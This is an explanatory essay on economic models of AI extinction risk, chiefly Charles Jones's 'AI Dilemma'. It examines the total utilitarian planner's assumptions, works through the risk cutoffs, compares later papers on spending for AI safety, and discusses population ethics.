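# Letting a total utilitarian planner decide about AI: assumptions and objections

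## What is being assumed when a planner decides about AI?

Some economists treat the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a gamble that humanity as a whole can take or decline. The gamble could bring faster economic growth and perhaps longer lives, or it could end with AI killing everyone. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, built two small models of this gamble in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) to study when people should continue rapid progress in AI and when they should stop. The final version, *The AI Dilemma*, appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024.

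A model of this kind needs a decision-maker with a way to rank futures. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the pseudonymous blogger harsimony (2024) states two assumptions before introducing any mathematics. The first is that society can make a collective decision about AI ("a big if!"), and the second is that it decides as a total utilitarian social planner would. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of welfare over everyone who ever lives.

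The two assumptions are independent. Someone could think that the sum of welfare is the right measure but doubt that anyone is in a position to act on it, or could imagine a world government that controls every data centre but deny that it should base its decisions on that sum. Each assumption also combines several claims, and most objections target only one of them.

### The planner as a benchmark

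A social planner is an imagined single decision-maker who chooses for everyone in an economy by maximising a social welfare function, a rule that ranks outcomes by the welfare of all individuals. The planner still faces physical limits and cannot distribute more than the economy produces. Economists compare what the planner would choose with what separate firms or states choose for themselves, and interpret the gap as the welfare lost because each ignores its effects on everyone else.

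Recent models of AI deployment use the planner in this way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes two rivals in a winner-takes-all race to deploy artificial general intelligence. The planner feels no pressure to be first, and counts the loss from a catastrophe (D) twice because both players would suffer it. If π is the chance that deployment goes safely and I is a cost incurred whether or not it does, the planner deploys only when the prize is worth more than (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π. With π = 0.9, I = 1 and D = 10, the prize must exceed about 3.3. If the planner counted only one player's loss, the threshold would be about 2.2.

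In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), investors treat wages and the risk of a common disaster as given when they choose how much AI capacity to install. The planner accounts for how both change when all firms change capacity together. Under some conditions, a small coordinated cut in capacity raises human welfare.

Jones uses the planner differently. His models contain no rivals and no market outcome to compare with, so the result is the highest risk of extinction the planner would accept. That result is easy to misread as advice, but Jones warns that he is not offering a sharp answer to whether people should shut down AI, and he explicitly sets aside how anyone could achieve a shutdown.

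Economists have long tended to skip that last question, and Holcombe (2019) objects to this. His example is Paul Samuelson's article on public goods, "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure", which contains no analysis of how a government would succeed where the market fails. Holcombe argues that it could be a theory of government spending only if the government were an omniscient benevolent dictator. The planner can still serve as a benchmark, but moving from "the planner would stop" to "a government should be told to stop" requires an account of actual governments.

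### What it takes for society to decide

The collective assumption has four parts: one decider, full control, agreed probabilities and a single choice.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982) that utilitarianism must assume a supreme body that chooses for society as a whole, decades before anyone applied the point to AI. Their reason was that utilitarianism offers a criterion for public action as well as a way to judge how society is going. States can exist without such a body, so assuming one is already a political commitment. Sen and Williams also report the reply that the utilitarian criterion might itself favour dispersed authority. A benchmark can avoid the assumption, since one can rank two futures without supposing that anyone is able to choose between them, but the problem returns when someone wants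 to act on the ranking.

Jones's follow-up, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), supports, in most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), Chevalier points out that Jones "does not spell out what entity" would do the spending. She considers a natural extension in which each national government spends on behalf of its own citizens, so countries can free-ride on one another.

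Full control means that the planner's choice takes effect. If Jones's planner declines AI, nobody builds it secretly or in another country, and consumption keeps growing at 2 per cent a year while 1 per cent of people die each year, forever. A model can relax this assumption. The planner in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* decides how much AI capacity firms install but has no more power than private investors over what the AI agents then do with it.

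The planner also needs a single number for the chance of extinction, and Jones grants that experts disagree about it. In his simpler model he tries 1 per cent and 2 per cent a year and calls both values completely made up. In the richer model he solves for the highest risk worth taking, so he doesn't have to estimate the actual risk. That is sensible for a modeller, but anyone who uses the result still has to judge whether the actual risk is above or below that maximum, and the same experts will disagree about that. They may also disagree about the growth and mortality figures.

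Lastly, the planner chooses only once. In Jones's richer model, the entire risk comes at the moment of adoption. harsimony worries about a society that applies the same rule at several turning points. If a planner accepts a 10 per cent chance of extinction ten times, humanity has a 35 per cent chance of surviving. Choosing once also rules out waiting. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until safety research has lowered the risk, and says his calculations apply once the risk can fall no further.

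### What it takes to be a total utilitarian

Sen took utilitarianism apart in *Utilitarianism and Welfarism* (1979), an article that criticises the doctrine without disputing that consequences are what count. As Sen and Williams summarise the result, utilitarianism combines consequentialism, welfarism and sum-ranking. A total utilitarian planner who faces an uncertain future needs two further commitments, one about population and one about risk. An example of each:

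- Consequentialism: only consequences matter. If breaking an AI treaty and keeping it would lead to the same future, the planner doesn't care which happens.
- Welfarism: within the consequences, only welfare matters. A future in which machines take every political decision ranks level with a self-governing one if people are equally well off in both.
- Sum-ranking: welfare adds up across people. A gain of 5 to one person outweighs a loss of 2 to each of two others.
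- Extra people add to the sum. The birth of a child who will have a good life improves the outcome even if nobody else benefits.
- Risk counts at its expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. An even chance of 200 units of welfare or none ranks level with a certain 100.

Sen and Williams thought the first three assumptions already left a thin picture of a person. Once the planner has recorded each individual's welfare, nothing else about that individual matters. They compared people under this scheme to petrol tanks in a study of national petrol consumption. Their complaint also applies to average utilitarianism, since dividing the total by the number of people doesn't restore the information lost in adding it up.

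Whether extra people add to the sum is a question about which welfare function the planner uses. Three are common. Total utilitarianism adds welfare up. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by welfare per person (in the AI models, usually per person at each moment). A worst-off-first rule looks only at whoever has least, which is how economists commonly interpret the philosopher John Rawls's "difference principle". Suppose that at most three people will ever live and that their welfare could turn out in three ways:

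| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total | Average | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 6 | 2 | 18 | 6 | 2 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Z | 10 | 4 | never born | 14 | 7 | 4 |

The total utilitarian picks X, the average utilitarian picks Z, and the worst-off-first planner picks Y. The same three people live in X and Y, so the total and average utilitarians must rank those two outcomes the same way. Their rankings can differ only when the number of people changes, as it does in Z.

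The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick saw that utilitarians had largely overlooked the choice between maximizing total and average happiness, and he favored the total. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he argued that population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness reaches its maximum, even if the average falls along the way.

Accepting one of these parts does not commit anyone to the others. The worst-off-first rule keeps consequentialism and welfarism but drops the sum. Jones makes his case for spending on AI safety without placing any value on future generations. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) adopts a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on particular people, here those already alive. He still finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often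 worth accepting. So a planner's willingness to take large risks does not by itself show that the planner is a total utilitarian.

### The quantities in the sum

Jones writes social welfare in the richer model as

U = ∫ e^(−ρt) · N(t) · u(c(t)) dt, summed from today to infinity.

At each date t, N(t) people are alive and each consumes c(t). Flow utility, u(c), is the welfare a person gets from one year of life at that level of consumption. Jones sets the welfare of being dead at zero, so any year worth living has positive value and a future without people has zero value.

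Curvature, written γ, is how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Jones uses the formula u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) for flow utility, where ū is a constant that he picks to match how much people value their lives today. With γ = 2 and ū = 7, the formula becomes 7 − 1/c. If c = 1 is what the average American consumes now, that person's flow utility is 6. Doubling consumption raises it to 6.5, multiplying consumption by ten raises it to 6.9, and no amount of consumption raises it to 7. Flow utility has a ceiling whenever γ is above 1. At γ = 1 the formula becomes ū + log c, which rises slowly but without limit.

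The match to how people value their lives uses v(c), the value of a year of life measured in years of the person's own consumption. In American estimates, the value of a statistical life is around $10 million for a 40-year-old with perhaps 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

Extinction risk, δ, is the probability that AI kills everyone. Jones uses δ for a yearly risk in his simpler model and for a one-time risk in the richer one. The difference matters because yearly risk accumulates, so 1 per cent a year for ten years comes to nearly 10 per cent overall. The risk cutoff, δ*, is the highest one-time risk at which the planner still prefers developing AI to never developing it.

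The remaining factor, e^(−ρt), discounts future welfare. The rate ρ is pure time preference, the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less merely because it comes later. A pound next year is worth less than a pound today because today's pound can earn interest, whereas ρ discounts welfare itself. Births add people to the sum and deaths remove them, so for a given flow utility, each year's contribution shrinks at the effective discount rate, which is pure time preference minus the birth rate plus the death rate. Jones requires this rate to be positive, since otherwise the total would be infinite.

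The label "total utilitarian" becomes less precise when the question is how to weigh future well-being. Sidgwick held that when someone lives does not affect the value of their happiness, and he let future people count for less only where an action's effects on them are less certain. The mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey founded the economic theory of optimal saving on the same principle. His *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) calls discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible", though it holds population fixed and so addresses the timing of well-being, not the value of adding people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) accordingly defines the classical utilitarian good as the expected sum of well-being across generations, with no discount. It notes that economists have tended to favour a positive discount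 rate, while philosophers have insisted on equal weight.

Jones sides with the economists and discounts the future substantially. In his main calculations he sets pure time preference minus the birth rate at 1 per cent, so pure time preference must exceed 1 per cent as long as anyone is being born. If the birth rate matched his 1 per cent death rate, pure time preference would be 2 per cent, and a year of life a century from now would get about 14 per cent of the weight of a year today. Ramsey did examine discounting in the later part of his paper, with an illustration in which welfare loses half its weight every hundred years, or roughly 0.7 per cent a year. That is lower than any rate in Jones's main case.

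Sidgwick would also have objected that N(t) counts only humans, since he counted the pleasure and pain of every sentient being. Jones calls his planner "utilitarian" and describes the sum as discounted; the word "total" is harsimony's, and harsimony discounts too. The word fits the treatment of population, since each additional person alive at a given date adds a full share to that date's welfare, but it fits the treatment of time badly because later welfare is discounted. An objection to counting extra people therefore applies fully to Jones's planner, while an objection to letting the far future outweigh the present mostly doesn't apply to his main case, where the discount leaves the far future with very little weight.

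## How much extinction risk does the planner accept?

The planner in Jones's two models accepts anything from no extinction risk to a risk above 90 per cent, depending on the inputs. The two inputs that matter most are how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, and whether AI lengthens lives as well as raising incomes. A third input, the value of a year of life today, explains most of the gap between his answers and the much lower ones in a later paper.

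### Running AI for a limited time

In the simpler model, the planner switches on an advanced AI, runs it for T years and then switches it off for good. Consumption grows at rate g while the AI runs, and δ is the yearly risk that it kills everyone. Jones compresses the timing to keep the mathematics easy. All the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount forever, so T really measures how much AI to use. Running it for T years multiplies consumption by e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). For N people and pure time preference ρ, expected welfare is

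EU = e^(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(c₀e^(gT)).

Consider one more year of AI. It brings a probability δ of losing everything, which costs each person δ · u(c) for every future year. It also raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g · c · u′(c), where u′(c) is the welfare from one extra unit of consumption. The planner continues until the cost catches up with the gain:

δ · u(c) = g · c · u′(c), which rearranges to v(c) = g/δ.

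The left side of the second equation is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, since v(c) is u(c) divided by c · u′(c). It rises as people get richer, because each extra dollar matters less to them and they lose more by dying. The right side is the growth that AI brings per unit of risk.

Suppose AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction. The planner should then stop when v, which is about 6 for the average American today, reaches 10. With log utility (γ = 1) and today's consumption set to 1, v(c) = 6 + log c, so log c has to rise by 4 and consumption by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years at 10 per cent growth, and the chance of extinction during that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 per cent. With γ = 2, the formula becomes v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 per cent higher than today.

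| Curvature (γ) | Consumption at the stopping point (today = 1) | Years of AI | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

For comparison, Jones notes that American GDP per person has grown about eighteenfold since 1870. Even so, the gamble that the log planner accepts raises expected welfare by only about 12 per cent. Flow utility rises from 6 to 10, but the one-in-three chance of extinction reduces its expected value to 6.7.

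If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead, g/δ falls to 5. That is below 6, the value Jones sets for v today in each case, so the planner never switches the AI on. The break-even risk is 10/6, or about 1.7 per cent a year, for every value of γ. In this model, curvature affects only how long the planner keeps the AI running once it is worth switching on.

Oddly, the planner in the log case also accepts a higher total risk when AI is safer, because it runs the AI for much longer. At a yearly risk of 0.5 per cent, it would run the AI for 140 years and accept a total extinction risk of 50 per cent.

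Population size and pure time preference don't appear in the stopping rule, because N/ρ multiplies both the loss and the gain and so cancels. A world of eight million people and a world of eight billion should run the AI for equally long. An average utilitarian would also choose the same T, and so would someone who cared only about their own remaining years, since those years would replace N/ρ on both sides and cancel too. Rejecting total utilitarianism therefore won't change the one-in-three result in this model. Someone who dislikes that result can instead dispute the curvature, the growth rate, the risk, the value of life or the use of expected values.

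A more practical weakness is the assumption that growth stops when the AI is switched off. *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* (Houlden 2024) instead lets consumption grow at 2 per cent a year whenever AI is off, and spreads the risk over the years in which the AI runs. With utility close to logarithmic, 10 per cent growth under AI and a 1 per cent yearly risk, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. In another of Houlden's cases, the planner no longer uses AI at all. The discount rate also now affects the result, because ordinary growth takes time to arrive.

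Houlden then lets the planner wait six months for safety research. He assumes 30 per cent growth under AI and a yearly risk that the pause cuts from 1 per cent to either 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. The pause is worthwhile only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut. Otherwise, the loss from delayed growth outweighs the safety gain. In his best case, the pause raises the discounted value of the future by 3.27 per cent. He warns against taking the numbers too seriously. They depend heavily on his assumption about how much six months of research reduces the risk.

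### Adopting AI once and for all

Jones's richer model replaces the running time with a single choice between two permanent futures. Without AI, consumption grows at g₀ and people die at a yearly rate m₀. With AI, consumption grows faster and the death rate may fall, but there is a one-time risk δ that everyone dies on the day of adoption. The planner adopts AI if

U(without AI) < (1 − δ) · U(with AI).

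The two sides are equal at the risk cutoff,

δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI).

The case γ = 2 is simple enough to work out by hand. Flow utility is 7 − 1/c, and consumption starts at 1. Write r for the effective discount rate. For each person alive today, the discounted sum is then

U = 7/r − 1/(r + g).

The first term is the value of the future if everyone lived at the ceiling of 7 from the start. The second subtracts the shortfall, which shrinks as consumption grows. Jones assumes 2 per cent growth without AI. The death rate is 1 per cent, and pure time preference minus the birth rate is another 1 per cent, so r is 2 per cent. Without AI, the sum is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 350 − 25 = 325.

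If AI delivered infinite consumption immediately, an extreme version of what economists call a singularity, the shortfall would disappear and the sum would be 350. The cutoff would then be 1 − 325/350, or 7.1 per cent, so the planner would turn down infinite consumption for everyone if it came with a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

Multiplying 1/7 by 1/2 gives the same answer. People today already have a flow utility of 6 out of a possible 7, so infinite consumption can add at most one-seventh of the maximum. Ordinary growth would eventually close that gap anyway, and in discounted terms it closes half of it, so only the other half is a benefit of AI.

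With 10 per cent growth instead of infinite consumption, the shortfall is 1/0.12, or 8.3. The sum is 341.7 and the cutoff falls to 4.9 per cent. Jones repeats the exercise for other curvatures, and for an AI that halves the death rate to 0.5 per cent a year, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200:

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, same mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
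|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Initial population cancels here too, since it multiplies the value of both futures. Births and deaths affect the result only through r. If the birth rate equals the death rate and AI changes neither, r is the rate of pure time preference, and a planner who maximises average welfare at each moment gets the same cutoffs. So the figures for unchanged mortality don't depend on the total view either, though the figures for lower mortality do.

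### Why longer lives raise the cutoff so much

At γ = 2 and 10 per cent growth, halving mortality raises the cutoff from 4.9 to 29 per cent. With fewer deaths, each year's contribution to the sum shrinks more slowly, and r falls from 2 to 1.5 per cent. Living at the ceiling is then worth 7/0.015, or 467, up from 350. Subtracting a shortfall of 8.7 leaves 458 for the future with AI. The future without AI is worth 325, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/458, or 29 per cent.

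Growth contributes little to this cutoff. If AI halved mortality and left growth at 2 per cent, the cutoff would still be about 26 per cent. Halving mortality cuts r from 2 to 1.5 per cent, which makes the discounted number of life-years a third larger. A planner who counts only life-years, and can turn 3 of them into 4, will accept up to a one-in-four chance of losing them all. This is why the figures for halved mortality stay above 25 per cent however sharply the value of consumption falls.

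Jones says mortality improvements are in the same units as extinction risk because both change the number of years people live. Extra consumption adds less and less utility as consumption rises, whereas a person's 150th year counts as much as their 50th if they consume the same in both. He told the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research that this jump in the accepted risk was the surprise of the model. The result is open to objections that don't affect the cutoffs for growth alone, because some of the additional life-years belong to people who would exist only because AI made the population larger, and because the cutoff passes 90 per cent with much less discounting.

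### How close people are to the ceiling

In the models, γ and v together determine the highest flow utility anyone could reach. On a scale where the average American has 6 today, the maximum when γ is above 1 is 6 + 1/(γ − 1). This is 6.5 at γ = 3, 7 at γ = 2 and 106 at γ = 1.01. A planner with γ = 2 believes that the average American already has 86 per cent of the highest utility that consumption can provide. At γ = 1.01 the figure is below 6 per cent, so there is much more left to gain.

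The planner is cautious when the ceiling on utility is only slightly above today's level. A ceiling alone isn't enough, because utility is also bounded at γ = 1.01, and there the planner still accepts a 93 per cent chance of extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. At γ = 1 or below there is no ceiling, and the planner takes the gamble at any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and notes that much of economics uses γ above 1 anyway. But his dislike of the conclusion isn't evidence about how much better life could become.

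Economists have evidence on γ. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider values from 0.7 to 2, a range they say comfortably covers reasonable estimates. They also warn that in the usual utility function, γ governs both how people smooth consumption over time and how much extinction risk the planner accepts. These two attitudes may have little to do with each other. The data also can't show whether the utility curve keeps its shape at much higher consumption, because nobody has chosen between lives at today's American level and lives at 55 times that level.

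### Measured inputs and invented ones

The 2 per cent growth rate without AI matches US growth over the past 150 years. The 1 per cent annual death rate is more approximate, since it implies a life expectancy of 100. The value v = 6 comes from estimates of the value of a statistical life, but it also depends on annual consumption, which Jones puts at about $40,000 here and $56,000 in a later paper. At $56,000, a year of life worth $250,000 equals only 4.5 years of consumption, and the cutoff for infinite consumption at γ = 2 rises from 7.1 to about 9 per cent. The discount rate is an assumption that rests partly on ethical judgement.

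The benefits of AI are hypothetical. Jones says he picked 10 per cent growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt, and he doesn't estimate how likely AI is to halve mortality. He calls the yearly risks made up, but they appear only in the simpler model, so the cutoffs in the richer model depend only on guesses about the benefits.

Those guesses can determine whether the planner adopts AI. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. At γ = 2, a planner who believed either number would reject an AI that brought only 10 per cent growth, though 5 per cent is almost exactly at the cutoff. The same planner would readily adopt an AI that also halved mortality. Whether AI would cure diseases matters far more to this planner than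 whether it would bring 10 per cent growth or infinite wealth.

### A planner who accepts almost nothing

Growiec and Prettner reach a much more cautious conclusion with a similar method. Their planner compares a world in which humans stay in charge, with consumption growing at 1.75 per cent a year, to one in which AI takes over the economy. Growth after a takeover ranges from 5 to 40 per cent a year in their tables, because an automated economy could expand about as fast as computing hardware does. Their baseline has 30 per cent growth, a curvature of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 per cent. AI does nothing for mortality in it. The baseline planner would accept:

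- a one-time extinction risk at takeover of no more than 0.28 per cent;
- certain extinction at a later date, if it comes at least 196 years after takeover;
- a 1.2 per cent chance of extinction after 50 years, on top of a 0.003 per cent chance at takeover;
- no AI at all if the yearly risk keeps climbing with the logarithm of consumption.

They leave population size out of the formula. If the population grows steadily and AI doesn't change its growth rate, they point out, a total utilitarian does the same calculation with a lower discount rate, so here too the total view changes nothing else.

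The figure of 0.28 per cent is far below every cutoff in the table for Jones's richer model. Curvature can't be the reason, because 1.5 lies between his near-log case and his γ = 2 case. The difference comes from the value of life. Growiec and Prettner set flow utility to zero at the minimum consumption a person needs to survive, and measure consumption in multiples of that minimum. Their results imply a starting level of about 47,000, which would literally mean that people today consume 47,000 times what they need to stay alive. The number looks like a yearly amount in dollars, which would put the survival minimum at one dollar a year.

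With that starting point and a curvature of 1.5, people are already at 99.5 per cent of the ceiling, and AI has almost nothing left to offer them. A year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, or roughly $20 million if the unit is dollars. That is twice the usual American estimate for an entire remaining life. The table below keeps their growth and discount rates and changes only the value of a year of life, from the one their starting point implies to Jones's 6:

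| Curvature (γ) | Implied v in Growiec and Prettner | Risk accepted at that v | Risk accepted at v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

The two approaches give similar accepted risks under log utility, but at a curvature of 1.5 the results differ by a factor of more than 50. Someone could argue that humanity's survival is worth more than the sum of the values individuals place on their own lives, but choosing a survival minimum doesn't support that claim. For a planner who accepts standard estimates of the value of life, 16 per cent is the better figure for the accepted risk in this scenario, and Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that AI must be almost completely safe doesn't follow.

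### Paying to make AI safer

A planner who would accept a 5 per cent risk would still prefer a smaller one. Growiec and Prettner ask what share of consumption the planner would give up, every year and forever, to remove the risk completely. They report results for log utility only, because at higher curvature the planner either doesn't build AI or would give up almost all consumption. The planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption to avoid a 10 per cent chance of extinction at takeover. In the baseline, it would give up about 25 per cent to avoid a 1 per cent chance at takeover and another 1 per cent chance 50 years later.

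These shares are less extraordinary than they seem, because the planner pays them out of an economy growing at 30 per cent a year. If the planner gives up 87.5 per cent of consumption, the remaining eighth overtakes today's total within seven years. The result also depends much less on the disputed starting point. Replacing it with v = 6 lowers the payment from 87.5 to about 80 per cent. Still, the calculation gives only the maximum worth paying for perfect safety, and it can't serve as a budget because it leaves out whether money can buy that safety.

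Jones's 2025 paper assumes that someone will develop AI, models how far spending reduces the danger, and asks how much a representative person should spend. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000). As a rough comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent from Covid-19, though Jones sees little reason to think that amount was optimal.

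In the baseline, a 1 per cent extinction risk arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. A typical person aged 40 today will have about 30 years left when the risk arrives, worth roughly 120 years of consumption after discounting. Willingness to pay to eliminate the removable risk is therefore 120 × 1 per cent × 0.5 = 0.6 years of GDP. The first dollar of spending is worthwhile if the product of this figure, the fraction of removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates, and the number of years available exceeds 1. Here the product is 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3, so spending should be well above zero.

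The best amount to spend is 15.8 per cent of GDP in each of the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Halving either the initial risk or the value of life reduces the best share to 8.3 per cent. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best share is 5.9 per cent.

Jones then draws the uncertain inputs at random 10 million times. The initial risk, for example, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2 per cent, and the removable share anywhere between none and all. The best share of GDP to spend averages 8.1 per cent. It is at least 1 per cent, or about $850 per American a year, in 65 per cent of the draws and zero in 33 per cent. The zeros come from draws with a low risk, ineffective spending or both.

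The case for spending so far gives no weight to future generations. Including one further generation, equal in size to the present one, raises the baseline share from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent. A total utilitarian and a selfish 40-year-old can therefore agree that spending should be large, even if they disagree about the amount.

The weak point is the effectiveness of the spending. Jones has no data on how much extinction risk spending a year's GDP on safety research would remove, so he draws the figure from a uniform distribution between zero and 99 per cent of the removable risk. If the research were only a fifth as effective as in his baseline, the product above would fall from 3 to 0.6, and the best choice would be to spend nothing.

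## Should people who would exist only because of AI count?

Jones lets AI change how quickly people get richer and how quickly they die, but not the birth rate. harsimony finds this silly, because an AI that doubles lifespans and delivers infinite consumption could surely change the birth rate too, especially if AI systems, or human minds running as software ("ems"), count as people. harsimony therefore merges births and deaths into one rate of population growth, n, and lets AI raise it. The planner then risks everyone's life partly to create people who would otherwise never exist, and the risk it accepts can reach 100 per cent.

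### Faster population growth and the cutoff

Suppose AI delivers infinite consumption, so that everyone has the maximum flow utility ū every year. The population grows at rate n and the planner discounts welfare at rate ρ, so for each person alive today the future is worth ū/(ρ − n). To find the survival chance that the planner requires, divide the value of the future without AI by this amount:

1 − δ* = U(without AI) · (ρ − n)/ū.

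Only n varies on the right-hand side, so the required survival chance falls linearly as n rises and reaches zero when n equals ρ. The table uses Jones's γ = 2 case, where ū is 7, with a pure time preference of 2 per cent. Without AI, the population is stable and the future is worth 325.

| Population growth with AI | Value of the future with AI | Required survival chance | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
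| 0% | 350 | 92.9% | 7.1% |
| 0.5% | 467 | 69.6% | 30.4% |
| 1% | 700 | 46.4% | 53.6% |
| 1.5% | 1,400 | 23.2% | 76.8% |
| 1.9% | 7,000 | 4.6% | 95.4% |
| 2% | infinite | 0% | 100% |

At 2.5 per cent growth the formula gives a cutoff of 123 per cent, which is meaningless as a probability. harsimony notes that the model can recommend "risks greater than 1, whatever that means". Once n exceeds ρ, new people arrive faster than discounting shrinks their weight, so the sum grows without limit and ū/(ρ − n) no longer measures it. Jones avoids this by requiring ρ − n to be positive. Even then, as n approaches ρ, the planner accepts almost any risk short of certain extinction.

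harsimony reports a cutoff of 52 per cent when AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 per cent, yet says elsewhere in the same post that the required survival chance at 2 per cent growth is "basically zero". Both can't be true at one discount rate. With ρ at 2 per cent the required survival chance is exactly zero, and with ρ at 3 per cent the γ = 2 case gives a cutoff of about 54 per cent, so the two statements probably rest on different settings. One percentage point of discounting then separates a planner who accepts a coin flip from one who accepts anything. Even the lower figure has consequences. By harsimony's count, the median estimate of catastrophe among the sources in the post is 25 per cent, and this planner would go ahead. (Two variants in which extra people add less and less to the sum bring the 52 per cent down to 36 and 8 per cent.)

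Exponential growth can't last. At 2 per cent a year, 8 billion people would become more than 3 trillion in three centuries. A limit on population would make the planner's sum finite, but the planner would still accept a high risk of extinction. Suppose AI let the population jump to ten times its present size and then stay there, with lives no better or longer than now. The sum would be ten times as large, and the planner would accept up to a 90 per cent chance of extinction to get it. For a jump by a factor of K, the highest chance the planner would accept is 1 − 1/K.

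### Three ways of deciding who counts

Jones's cutoffs for longer lives also depend on counting extra people. Applying his formula under three rules about whose welfare the planner adds up shows how much. Jones calculates only the total utilitarian's cutoff, and the others are calculated here from his formula. All the figures use γ = 2, v = 6, pure time preference of 2 per cent and a birth rate of 1 per cent, with AI raising consumption growth from 2 to 10 per cent and cutting the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent.

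The total utilitarian counts everyone who ever lives. The effective discount rate falls from 2 to 1.5 per cent, and the cutoff is 29 per cent, as in Jones's table.

A planner who maximises average welfare at each moment ignores population size. This planner discounts only at ρ, so the discount rate is 2 per cent with or without AI, and the cutoff is 4.9 per cent. Longer lives make no difference, because average welfare in a given year is the same whether the people alive are 30 or 130 years old.

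A planner who counts only people alive on the day of the decision starts with today's population and watches it die off. Births add nothing. The effective rate is ρ plus the death rate, which is 3 per cent without AI and 2.5 per cent with it:

without AI: 7/0.03 − 1/0.05 = 213

with AI: 7/0.025 − 1/0.125 = 272

The cutoff is 1 − 213/272, or 21.6 per cent. So a planner who gave no weight to future people would still accept most of the risk that the total utilitarian accepts. If that planner stopped discounting (ρ = 0), the cutoff would rise to 52 per cent. Doubling everyone's remaining lifespan would justify a 50 per cent risk by itself, and the faster growth adds the other two points.

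The rules come apart more clearly if the birth rate can change as well:

| What AI does, besides raising consumption growth to 10% | Everyone who ever lives | Average at each moment | People alive today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the death rate, births unchanged | 29.0% | 4.9% | 21.6% |
| Halves the death rate, and the birth rate halves too | 4.9% | 4.9% | 21.6% |
| Raises the birth rate to 1.5%, deaths unchanged | 29.0% | 4.9% | 5.5% |

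In the middle row the population stays constant, and the total utilitarian's cutoff falls sharply to 4.9 per cent, although everyone still lives twice as long. This planner places no value on long lives as such. Two consecutive lives of 100 years add as much to the sum as one life of 200 years at the same level of consumption. Longer lives raised the cutoff in Jones's model only because he held the birth rate fixed, which made the population grow.

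Jones anticipates part of this worry. His second example, without discounting, has N people born each year who live for a fixed number of years with constant welfare. Doubling their lifespans doubles total welfare, so a utilitarian would accept up to a 50 per cent risk of extinction to achieve it. He concludes that the result doesn't depend on permanently faster population growth. He is right, but the example still requires a larger population, because births stay at N per year and twice as many people are therefore alive at any time. If births per year halved when lifespans doubled, total welfare would not change, and the utilitarian would accept no risk of extinction for the longer lives.

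Someone who finds Jones's 29 per cent persuasive because curing diseases would benefit the people cured isn't reasoning as a total utilitarian. That reasoning fits the column for people alive today better, where the figure is 21.6 per cent whatever happens to births.

### The repugnant conclusion

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether extra people count, mostly over an implication of total utilitarianism that Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. This is the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members have lives barely worth living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) quotes Parfit's original formulation.

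A world of ten billion people with a lifetime welfare of 100 each has a total welfare of 1,000 billion. A world of 1,001 billion people with a lifetime welfare of 1 each has a total of 1,001 billion, so a total utilitarian must prefer it.

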